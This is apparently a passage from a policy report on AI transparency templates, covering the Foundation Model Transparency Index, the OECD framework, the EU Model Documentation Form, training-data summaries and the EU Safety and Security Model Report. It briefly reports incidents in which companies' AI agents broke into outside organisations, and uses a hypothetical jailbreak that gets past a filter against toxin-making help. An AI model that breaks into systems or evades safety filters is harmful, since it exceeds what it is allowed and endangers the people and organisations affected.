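Governments can require answers, but their early questions were vague. Bommasani and colleagues compared their 100 indicators with six government policies as they stood in February 2024. The negotiated text of the EU AI Act matched 30 indicators, a proposed US transparency law 20, the G7 code of conduct 12, Canada's voluntary code 9, the commitments that companies made to the White House 7, and President Biden's executive order on AI 5. No policy covered 57 of the indicators, and none required anything about the people who label training data. Most called for descriptions of risks and safeguards without setting standards for how to test them. Biden's order required companies to report only to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

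The G7 code matched no upstream indicators. It came out of the Hiroshima Process, the group's talks on advanced AI, in October 2023. Under it, developers should publish transparency reports, but it sets no format for them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, supplied part of the missing format in February 2025 with a reporting framework, a questionnaire in seven sections on subjects such as how an organisation identifies risks, handles security and incidents, and labels AI-generated content.

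Twenty organisations answered in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. Everyone answers the same questions, so the framework meets the first condition of comparability, but it does much less for the other three. Answers are in free text, so each organisation supplies its own definitions and decides how much to reveal about its methods. The questions also concern the organisation, so answers need not refer to a particular model version. A reader can learn that two companies hire outside testers, but not which one's tests were harder to pass. The OECD publishes the answers without scoring them.

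NIST, the US standards institute, is working on documentation for models and datasets through "zero drafts", early texts that it prepares with public comment and then offers to standards organisations as a starting point. This should let companies and outsiders argue over definitions before anyone has to use them. As long as a text is a draft, though, developers cannot comply with it and auditors cannot check whether they do.

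The international standards body ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, already have finished standards. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including the records it keeps, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. The certificate covers management processes, so it doesn't show whether the numbers in a system card are right. ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the kinds of information that people may need about an AI system. It could give template writers a shared vocabulary, but they would still have to decide which items a frontier developer must publish and how to measure them.

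| Template or guidance | What is fixed | What developers decide | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports of Bommasani and colleagues | 100 fields | Context and method; whether to decline, with a reason | No one | Proposal from 2024 |
| Transparency Index of Wan and colleagues | 100 indicators and scoring rules | Whether to take part; many categories within an answer | Researchers check disclosure, mostly not accuracy | Latest edition December 2025 |
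| Briefs from the Frontier Model Forum | No fields | Whether and how to follow them | No outside body | New briefs up to July 2026 |
| Partnership on AI guidance | Recommendations by type of model and release | Whether and how to follow them | No outside body | Published in 2023, voluntary |
| OECD reporting framework | Questions | Free-text answers | The OECD publishes but does not score | First answers April 2025, voluntary |
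| NIST documentation standard | Nothing binding yet | Everything for now | No one yet | Draft |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI | Content of public documents | Certification auditors check processes | Published in 2023 |
| OpenAI blueprint | A call for comparable reports | Depends on any resulting law | Depends on any resulting law | Proposal from June 2026 |

### Independence against inside knowledge

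The best evidence for having independent authors write the template is how much companies leave undisclosed. On average, companies earned 9.2 of the 34 upstream points in 2025, against 17.8 of the 36 downstream points. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the size, languages, subjects or accessibility of their training data. If the companies had written the indicators together, they would probably have left out many of these fields, and the gaps would be much harder to see.

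IBM earned all 34 upstream points, so a company can answer the questions, but a frontier developer might find it harder. IBM's Granite model cost about $10 million and is aimed at businesses, which have good reason to reward a supplier for openness. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power. They suggest that companies see their spending on computing power as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data.

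The researchers' revisions are the best evidence for involving companies. After talking to developers, the index team stopped asking for every data source and asked only for the five largest. It also learned that a developer renting computers from a cloud company may not know how much energy those computers used, so it now gives the point if the developer says so and names the cloud company. This is fairer to the developer, but it may reward form over content.

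The team also found that developers classify capabilities, risks and safeguards differently, so in the 2025 indicators it asks each company for its own classification. This produces more accurate answers, because developers don't have to fit their work into the researchers' categories, but it makes the answers somewhat harder to compare. If one company lists "cybersecurity" as a single risk and another lists four kinds of cyberattack, both get the point and the reader has to match the lists.

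Outsiders can also be slow to notice a new subject. The index team wrote its latest indicators in early 2025, and none is devoted to the controls on internal use that OpenAI describes in its card for Astra.

Developers' inside knowledge is most useful for deciding how to run a test and which details could help an attacker. It gives them no special right to decide whether the public should learn a model's size or what it was tested for. It would be sensible for developers to propose definitions and warn about hazards, and for an outside body to choose the subjects, set the units and keep fields visible when developers decline to fill them in. The index comes close to this, since companies comment on their scores but the researchers decide them.

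But the researchers can't make companies take part in the index. Ten of the 23 companies they approached in 2025 ended up with no score. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this sort of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The three highest scorers that year, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Companies fill in the EU's Model Documentation Form, by contrast, to meet duties under the AI Act.

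## The EU Model Documentation Form

The Model Documentation Form is the European Union's template for the records that providers of general-purpose AI models must keep. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required these providers to hold technical documentation for regulators and to give downstream providers the information they need to build on a model. The Form combines both sets of information in one document. It is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the Act.

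The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers the Form as a download and lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that its documentation meets the Act's requirements.

### What a provider enters

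The Model Documentation Form is an appendix to the Transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani) and has eight groups of fields. Nuria Oliver chaired the group that wrote the Form, and Rishi Bommasani, lead author of the first Transparency Index, was vice-chair.

The general information group lists the provider's legal name, the model's exact identifier, the names of all public versions the document covers, and the release dates worldwide and in the EU. A provider that built on someone else's model names that model and its version. Regulators also get evidence that the model is authentic, such as a hash (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes). The document has its own date and version number. These fields require more exact version information than most system cards give.

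Under model properties, the provider describes the architecture and main design choices, ticks the kinds of input and output the model handles, and gives the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Under distribution and licences, the provider tells regulators how it sells the model in the EU and whether customers can download it or only send it requests. In separate entries, it tells downstream providers how they can get the model and what type of licence it has.

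The use group contains the intended uses, the kinds of AI system that can include the model, and a link to the acceptable use policy. Downstream providers also get three entries on the tools, hardware and software they will need. For intended uses, a provider can describe either what its model is for or which uses it restricts or prohibits. One provider could write "translation, customer support and programming help", and another "no surveillance and no medical diagnosis". Both entries would be complete, but a buyer couldn't tell from them which model suits translation better. The 2019 model card called for both kinds of information.

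The provider explains the main steps of the training process, what it optimised the model for, and why it made its key choices. The Form includes a sample answer of about 80 words, in which the company starts from random weights, trains the model to predict the next word, and then trains it further on human preferences. That description would fit many chatbots, so a regulator would learn very little from an answer with the same level of detail.

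The data group is the longest. The model provider ticks the types of data it used and where they came from, with boxes for web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data and data collected by other means. Regulators also receive the amount of data and descriptions of how the model provider obtained and selected it, which subjects, regions and languages it covered, and how the model provider looked for illegal content and bias. Downstream providers get only the types, the origins and a description of how the model provider cleaned and processed the data.

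The last two groups cover computation and energy. They fix some of the unit problems that made Llama 2's entries in the sample transparency report hard to interpret. The Form separates calendar days from hardware days (the combined running time of the chips), and the provider must explain what period it measured. The provider reports training energy in megawatt-hours. If a cloud company won't supply the necessary data, the provider can enter "N/A" but must disclose what information it lacks.

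The entry for computation during use is much looser. The provider chooses a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and the hardware to run it on, then reports how many operations the task took. Oliver and Bommasani left energy out of this entry because it depends on more than the model. The result can be compared with another provider's only if both pick similar tasks. The Commission can adopt a common method for these measurements, but until it does, each provider describes its own.

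### Who gets which figure

The right-hand side of the Form has three columns, one each for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers. A cross in a column means that reader may receive the entry. Several fields also have two versions, a precise one for the AI Office and a rougher one for other readers.

The table shows an invented model with 7.3 × 10¹⁰ parameters (73 billion) that took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

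| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Training computation | 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ operations | Nothing |
| Training data | 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens | 5 × 10¹³ tokens | Nothing |
| Training time | 80 calendar days and 7 × 10⁵ days of work by Nvidia H100 chips | 1–3 months | Nothing |

The Form has eight ranges for model size, measured in parameters, and some are very wide. Models with 101 billion and 499 billion parameters fall in the same range, although one is almost five times the size of the other, while a model with 99 billion falls in the range below. The top range covers everything above a trillion, so it includes models of both 1.1 trillion and ten trillion parameters. A downstream provider can use the range to get a rough idea of a model's size, but not to rank the largest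 models or work out their running costs.

An order of magnitude is even coarser, since it can hide a tenfold difference in training computation. The Form has no rule on whether to round up, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could appear as 10²⁴ or 10²⁵. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the AI Office, which supervises those models, gets the figure to two significant digits. The less precise figure goes to authorities that don't have to decide whether a model poses systemic risk.

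Readers can also learn more from the rough figures by combining them. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A national authority that received the size range and the token count for the invented model could calculate that training took roughly 1.5 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a much narrower estimate than 10²⁵ alone. The rule fails for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, as many large ones now do. The AI Office can use the same calculation to check whether a provider's exact figures for size, tokens and operations are consistent, which is a good reason to collect all three.

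Fifteen fields have a recommended length, from 20 words for the architecture to 400 each for the training process and the search for unsuitable data. These lengths add up to about 3,000 words, of which a downstream provider receives about 1,100. The recommended lengths keep the work manageable for a small company and make answers similar in length, but a provider can fill 400 words without being specific. Twenty words on the architecture leave room for little more than "a transformer" and a few details.

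### The rules around the Form

Companies that sign the code can use a layout other than the Form, but they must have documented all the information the Form covers by the time they release a model in the EU. They must also update the records when something relevant changes and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. Following the code doesn't conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

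Downstream providers should receive the entries meant for them without having to ask. If they request more information to understand the model's abilities and limits or to meet their own legal duties, the company must answer within a reasonable time and, except in exceptional circumstances, no later than 14 days after the request. The code requires signatories to publish contact details for such requests. Companies can still protect trade secrets.

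The AI Office must request the entries intended for it, stating a legal basis and a purpose, and can request only items that are strictly necessary for its work at the time. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk AI system that one company built on another company's model. All recipients must keep the information confidential.

The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the information, so the public has no right to see a completed Form. The Commission's page for the code has the blank Form and a list of signatories but no completed Forms, so visitors can't tell whether a signatory uses the Form or another layout.

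Providers of free and open-source models are exempt if they meet the Act's conditions, which include publishing the model's weights and information about its architecture. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A company that becomes a provider by fine-tuning another company's model only has to document its own changes.

### No field for test results

The Form has no field for a benchmark score, a refusal rate or a danger threshold. The entries on illegal content and bias cover the company's methods, so a company can describe a filter without reporting how much the filter caught or how biased the finished model is. Oliver and Bommasani followed the AI Act's list of documents for all general-purpose models, and evaluation results appear in a separate part of the Act that applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers of those models report their testing to the AI Office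 in a Safety and Security Model Report.

Downstream providers don't receive the Model Report, and the part of the Form they see has no field for evaluation results. A company that wanted to use Claude Haiku 5.5 to click through web forms would find nothing in the Form about prompt injection, and would have to check Anthropic's published documents or send a request under the 14-day rule. The Form lists the required hardware and the maximum input length, which engineers need, but it contains too little to choose between two models on safety or quality.

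### How the Form took shape

Experts proposed the first version of the Transparency chapter on 14 November 2024, according to the entry *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, introduced the Form. The chairs wrote that they wanted to make compliance easier by giving signatories one place to record the necessary information. The draft's overview contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk. It had no key performance indicators, the numerical measures that would have helped outsiders judge how well companies were keeping their commitments.

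The most prominent objections to that draft were about other parts of the code. Fortune (2025) reported that major copyright holders thought it "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to authors trying to enforce their rights. Some lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act complained that the draft heavily weakened the requirement to test models for systemic risks. The Form remained in the final code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

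The Form has much in common with the transparency reports that Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024, but those reports were meant to be public. The AI Act names regulators and downstream providers as the readers of this documentation, so a code for complying with the Act could hardly require companies to publish it.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the Form confidential, because companies are more likely to give regulators a model's exact size and training computation if their competitors won't see them. The Transparency Index found that most companies publish little about how they build their models, so regulators probably learn more from confidential records than the public would from voluntary ones. The drawback is that outside researchers can't catch errors like the one in Llama 2's energy entry, because only an official who requests a Form sees those figures.

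In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford compare rules on disclosing training data to nutrition labels on food. They argue that such rules often fall short of their aims because policymakers give too little weight to research on which disclosures work.

### A public template for training data

The AI Act also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a model. The Commission released a template for this summary on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the code. Unlike the Form, the template is mandatory. The Commission described it as a common minimum baseline for what providers should tell the public (*Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, 2025).

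| | Model Documentation Form | Public summary of training content |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Optional layout for mandatory records | Mandatory template |
| Readers | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers | Anyone |
| Subject | The model, its training and its use | Training data only |
| Open-source models | Exempt under certain conditions, unless they pose systemic risk | Included |
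| Models released before August 2025 | Transition period applies | Summary due by 2 August 2027 |

The template is a six-page document with three sections. The first covers the provider, the model and the types of data. The second lists the data sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, data crawled from websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The third covers how the company respected opt-outs from copyright holders and removed illegal content. The Form's boxes for data origins use the template's definitions, which should let the AI Office check a company's confidential answers in the Form against its public answers in the template.

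The Commission's *General FAQ* allows providers of older models to leave gaps if the information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to find, but they have to state and justify the gaps. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, there will be no audits of the content itself, although the Commission can act on complaints.

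Open Future, a think tank that had drafted its own blueprint for the summary, welcomed the template's categories but wanted more detail. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the AI Office replaced precise figures for the size and make-up of datasets with broad ranges. The template also calls for the top 10% of crawled domain names by volume. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future expects these lists to be almost identical, because all the major developers train on more or less the same public material.

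### Grades for the published summaries

These summaries are the best evidence of how companies fill in an official EU template, because outsiders can read them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the template down into 242 checks, two of which cover the field for the provider's name and contact details. A summary scores 1, 0.5 or 0 on each check, and important questions count for more. The scores produce two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether readers can find it, understand it and act on it).

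In January 2026 the researchers could find only five documents to grade, and none came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. It followed the template closely and marked sections that didn't apply. Microsoft's "data summary" for Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. It had missing sections, and Microsoft answered a question about training data by writing that it follows all laws on personal information. The researchers weren't sure that Microsoft had meant the document as its official summary.

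Blankvoort and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the template. Much of it is filled in with free text, so providers answered the same question in different forms and the researchers had to judge each answer individually. They would have preferred tighter limits on what providers can enter.

More companies had published summaries by the time enforcement began. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, the research group at Trinity College Dublin to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, counted 39 in early August. The average grades were about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Several problems recurred:

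- Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which edition they had used, so readers couldn't work out which pages were in the training data.
- No provider listed the specific websites it had crawled, although the template calls for them. Open Future's prediction about identical lists therefore remains untested.
- Some wording was too loose to rely on. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content.
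- Google covered whole families of models with one document, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries that often showed real differences within a family.
- Some summaries were hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

The lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations, but the grades alone don't prove that. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and they count the template's optional questions as mandatory to reward companies that answer them, so a summary with only the legal minimum will lose points. Missing website lists and crawler names are stronger evidence, because the template explicitly calls for both.

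By early December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Small and open developers still rank highest. Two summaries from the French company Pleias got an A+ for usefulness, as did Apertus. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which the lab could find a summary, but DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent now have them too.

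The tracker also lists 46 models that, according to the lab's preliminary analysis, need a summary but don't appear to have one. They include GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and several models from IBM and Writer. IBM did very well in the Transparency Index, so a company can be open in one format and still seem not to have published a mandatory document. Some of the missing summaries may exist on pages the lab hasn't found.

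Will Orr argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that disclosing the contents of datasets won't make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind their choices stay hidden. The Form has fields for some of this, including how a company selected its data and why it made its main training decisions, but only regulators receive those entries.

### How much of the Form outsiders could fill in

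Researchers at Bundesdruckerei, a company owned by the German state, tried to answer 21 questions from the Form and its chapter for 39 models from 13 providers, using public information (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*). They searched company websites, model cards and technical publications between March and May 2026. They scored each answer 0 for no information, 1 for partial information or 2 for clear and verifiable information.

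The totals ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42. Companies scored well on the model's name, architecture and access, and worst on computation and energy, where the average was 11.5%. The researchers found no figure for training energy for 33 of the 39 models. They also had some trouble applying the questions consistently. The human scorer and an automated one initially disagreed on 27.4% of answers, and still disagreed on 16.2% after the team wrote more detailed scoring notes.

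Signatories of the code scored only slightly higher than other companies. Their lead was mostly in information for downstream providers, such as intended uses, and one of the 21 questions was whether the company had signed. This suggests that signing has done little to make companies' records public, at least up to May 2026. Signatories may still be following the code, since they may have complete records that they keep private. An agency choosing a model would find the same large gaps on energy and computation whether or not the supplier had signed.

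### What the AI Office has requested

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which draws on Andreas Mätzler's work as a lawyer for AI providers. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions.

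Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests. The first covered security, external evaluation and post-release monitoring, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The second required more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed training summary or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office to supply summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. Companies that ignore a request, or answer it inaccurately or incompletely, risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office can also go on to evaluate a model itself.

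Mondaq doesn't mention the Model Documentation Form in its description of either set. That may be because officials can easily see that a public summary is missing, but have to request the Form to find out that it is missing or careless. Downstream providers may notice sooner, because they should already have their share of the entries. They can complain to the AI Office through the reporting channel it has opened for them.

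Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the Commission didn't name the companies it asked for information. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026). A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

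Three days later Euronews named two recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its report, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), connects the requests to incidents that summer in which the companies' AI agents broke into outside organisations. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, none of which has a field in the Form.

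## Required arguments: the EU Safety and Security Model Report

In the Safety and Security Model Report, the developer of a model with systemic risk explains to the AI Office why it considers the model safe enough to release. The EU's code of practice sets the questions the developer must answer but leaves the layout open, with no boxes to fill in, standard headings or recommended lengths. One company can write a single long argument, while another can refer the AI Office to documents it already has and fill in the rest.

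The questions are in the code's Safety and Security chapter, written by groups that Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired. Companies that sign the chapter produce a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out their general rules for handling systemic risk, and a Model Report, which shows how they applied those rules to a particular model. xAI signed only this chapter and must submit both documents to the AI Office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

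### What the developer has to explain

Measure 7.1 covers the model itself. The developer describes its architecture, training, abilities and behavioral tendencies, and how it differs from the company's other models. It also explains how risks and safeguards differ between versions, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's case. The developer then sets out how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The developer can provide links for this, so OpenAI could link to its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave.

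Measure 7.2 sets out the core of the report. The developer must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margin. The margin allows for errors and changes, such as testers failing to draw out everything the model can do or users bypassing the safeguards. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and explain how it decided to go ahead and whether governments or outside evaluators influenced the decision.

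Suppose a developer's tests show that its model could guide a beginner through most of the work of making a known toxin. The developer releases the model anyway because a filter stops 99% of such requests. The case for release depends on the filter. The conditions under which that case would fail include a jailbreak that gets past the filter, the theft of the model's weights, and a new product that runs the model without the filter.

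Measure 7.3 covers the evidence. The developer describes how it searched for risks, how each risk could lead to harm, and how likely and severe it expects the harm to be. It compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. It also reports all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with the tasks, scoring and elicitation behind them. Requiring all relevant results should stop developers from showing only the tests that went well, although each developer still decides which tests are relevant.

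The developer must also state what access and resources it gave its testers. The chapter treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, so the AI Office would notice if a developer allowed only three. Testers must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, and they must test it with tools similar to those it will have in ordinary use.

The code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. They let an official see what the model actually did, which a score can hide. For example, a model may seem harmless because a software fault kept ending its attempts early. Five samples will usually reveal a common fault but often miss a rare one:

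| Share of attempts with the fault | Chance that five random samples include at least one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 5% | 23% |

An official would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one attempt in twenty. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it first needs a reason to suspect a problem.

The rest of Measure 7.3 requires the developer to describe all its safety measures and their limitations, the attackers its security should withstand, and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months, including by using other AI systems.

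Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, and to explain why it chose those evaluators. A developer that used no independent evaluators must show that it qualified for an exemption, either because it searched early (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days) and found nobody qualified, or because its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model meets that second standard if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (small increases that add no material risk don't count), and no other known difference would materially raise the risk.

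Under Measure 7.5, the developer reports anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape. Examples include a much more efficient architecture or written reasoning that has become harder for people to follow. This information could help the AI Office anticipate what other developers will soon be able to do.

### Updates and delivery

Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for release. Examples include a serious incident involving the model or a similar one, and a better testing method that shows the original tests were inadequate. If a signatory changes the model enough to require an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

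Each of the company's most capable models also needs an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed since the last report, the company will release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk. At the current pace of releases, the six-month rule may rarely matter, because a model that falls out of a company's most capable group no longer needs the regular update. OpenAI, for example, published its cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra a little over four months apart.

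Measure 7.7 requires the company to give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The company can remove only what national security laws require it to withhold. It must provide updates within five business days of approving them internally.

A company can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must send an interim report with its reasons for release and the changes to the risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to include the test results under Measure 7.3, so the public could be using the model for three weeks before officials see most of the evidence.

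### Why stock answers are harder to write

A company could reuse the Form's sample answer on training for years with small changes. Reusing a Model Report would be harder, because its random samples and test results have to come from the model in question, and the reasons for release must fit those results. If a company writes that its safeguards make the risk acceptable, the AI Office can look for the tests of those safeguards in the same document.

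The link between Measures 7.2 and 7.6 also discourages vague wording. If a developer says its justification would no longer hold after "a jailbreak that works in most attempts", it has to update its report when somebody publishes one. Listing "a material change in circumstances" instead commits the developer to very little, but the AI Office can notice the vagueness and ask what the phrase means.

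Developers can still use stock text. In August 2025, METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models, released a sample framework based on the code. Anyone can copy its example wording, which has placeholders and includes a section on the contents of Model Reports. METR revised the sample in November to show which parts come from the code, which from California's law on frontier AI (SB 53), and which from good practice elsewhere.

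In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the framework it uses for the EU code, OpenAI promises "a justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", which is almost exactly the wording of Measure 7.2. Borrowed wording is less of a problem in a framework, where a company promises to follow a process, than in a Model Report, where it has to show the outcome. But a company could write a long and specific report that argues badly, and AI Office staff would have to be able to recognize the bad arguments.

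### Risk tiers and the limits of comparison

The freedom that lets signatories make specific arguments also makes their reports harder to compare. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory defines its own systemic risk tiers, the levels of dangerous ability that help it decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must describe what a model can do, be measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The signatory decides how many tiers to have, where they begin, and how to use them.

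OpenAI sorts abilities related to chemical and biological weapons into three tiers, while Anthropic distinguished between known and new weapons when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5. The table applies Anthropic's distinction to the abilities in OpenAI's tiers.

| What the model can do | OpenAI | Anthropic's distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Little more than a search engine can, or give minor help to experts | Tier 1 | Probably neither |
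| Help a beginner make a known biological or chemical threat | Tier 2 | Known weapons |
| Use laboratory equipment to make a regulated pathogen without human help | Tier 3 | Known weapons |
| Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent | Tier 3 | New weapons |

The companies would probably classify a model differently if it could make a regulated pathogen by itself but couldn't design a new one. OpenAI would put it in the top tier because no human took part, but Anthropic's distinction depends on whether the weapon is new. An official who read "highest tier" in one report and "threshold for new weapons not reached" in the other might think the second model was safer, even if both had the same abilities.

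Developers that use identical definitions could still get different results if they measure against different baselines. OpenAI measures the help a model gives to beginners against the tools available in 2021. Suppose beginners complete 20% of a set of laboratory tasks with 2021 tools, 35% with today's public tools, and 45% with a new model. OpenAI would report an increase of 25 percentage points, while a developer that used today's tools as its baseline would report 10 and might place the model in a lower tier. An advantage of the older baseline is that it doesn't rise whenever a company releases a more dangerous model.

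Signatories can also express risk estimates in different forms. The code accepts both a rating such as "moderate" and a probability range with the expected damage in euros. OpenAI says it uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, so an outsider with the same scores might not place the model in the same tier.

OpenAI's documents use two scales. OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the *Frontier Governance Framework* as focused on specific legal obligations. Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. The top cybersecurity level in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is Tier 3, for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. If Critical corresponds to Tier 3, Astra is already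 at the top level, and OpenAI would need to add a fourth to meet the requirement for a tier that the model hasn't reached.

OpenAI's tiers for manipulation are less developed. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks and define tiers for each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people. OpenAI's public framework has tables for the first three, but describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The company may have defined tiers for manipulation in the confidential version that the AI Office receives.

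### What companies have done so far

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the code's third draft with what companies were already doing. They searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

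This is good evidence that the drafters didn't invent most of the requirements, but much weaker evidence that companies meet them. Stelling and colleagues stress that they weren't judging legal compliance. A relevant passage may describe only part of what a measure requires, and the study covers promises as well as practices. The final chapter has ten commitments instead of the draft's 16, so the results don't carry over directly to Measures 7.1 to 7.7.

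The code's questions can help readers compare companies' rules, even when the answers differ. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, places the code's measures on decision-making beside the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The comparison includes Meta even though it hasn't signed the code.

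By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had separate frameworks for their legal duties. OpenAI published its framework in May 2026, and it also serves as the framework that California requires. The AI Act defines systemic risk without any figures, but OpenAI's definition includes a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has its own tiers and covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A reader who wants to know which threshold would stop a release may have to check both documents for each company.

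Companies send the full Model Reports to the AI Office, and the code requires them to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outsiders therefore have to judge signatories mainly by their frameworks and system cards. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) cites the company's system cards, outside testers and Model Spec as part of its work to support the code. These could supply much of the material for a Model Report, but they don't show whether OpenAI has set out the conditions under which its case for releasing Astra would fail.

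A full Model Report should explain security and external evaluation in detail, yet the AI Office asked about both in its first formal requests. Some of the requests may have gone to companies that haven't signed the code, or the AI Office may have found signatories' answers insufficient. Mätzler also notes that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, which should help it check companies' arguments.

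### Burden, confidentiality and vague wording

During the drafting, companies objected to the amount of work. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, argued that developers should update Model Reports only after a major change in a model's risk profile. The final code keeps regular updates for the most capable models, although the three exceptions make them easier to avoid. The law firm Latham & Watkins also warned in *EU AI Act* that the code's extensive obligations could conflict with companies' existing processes.

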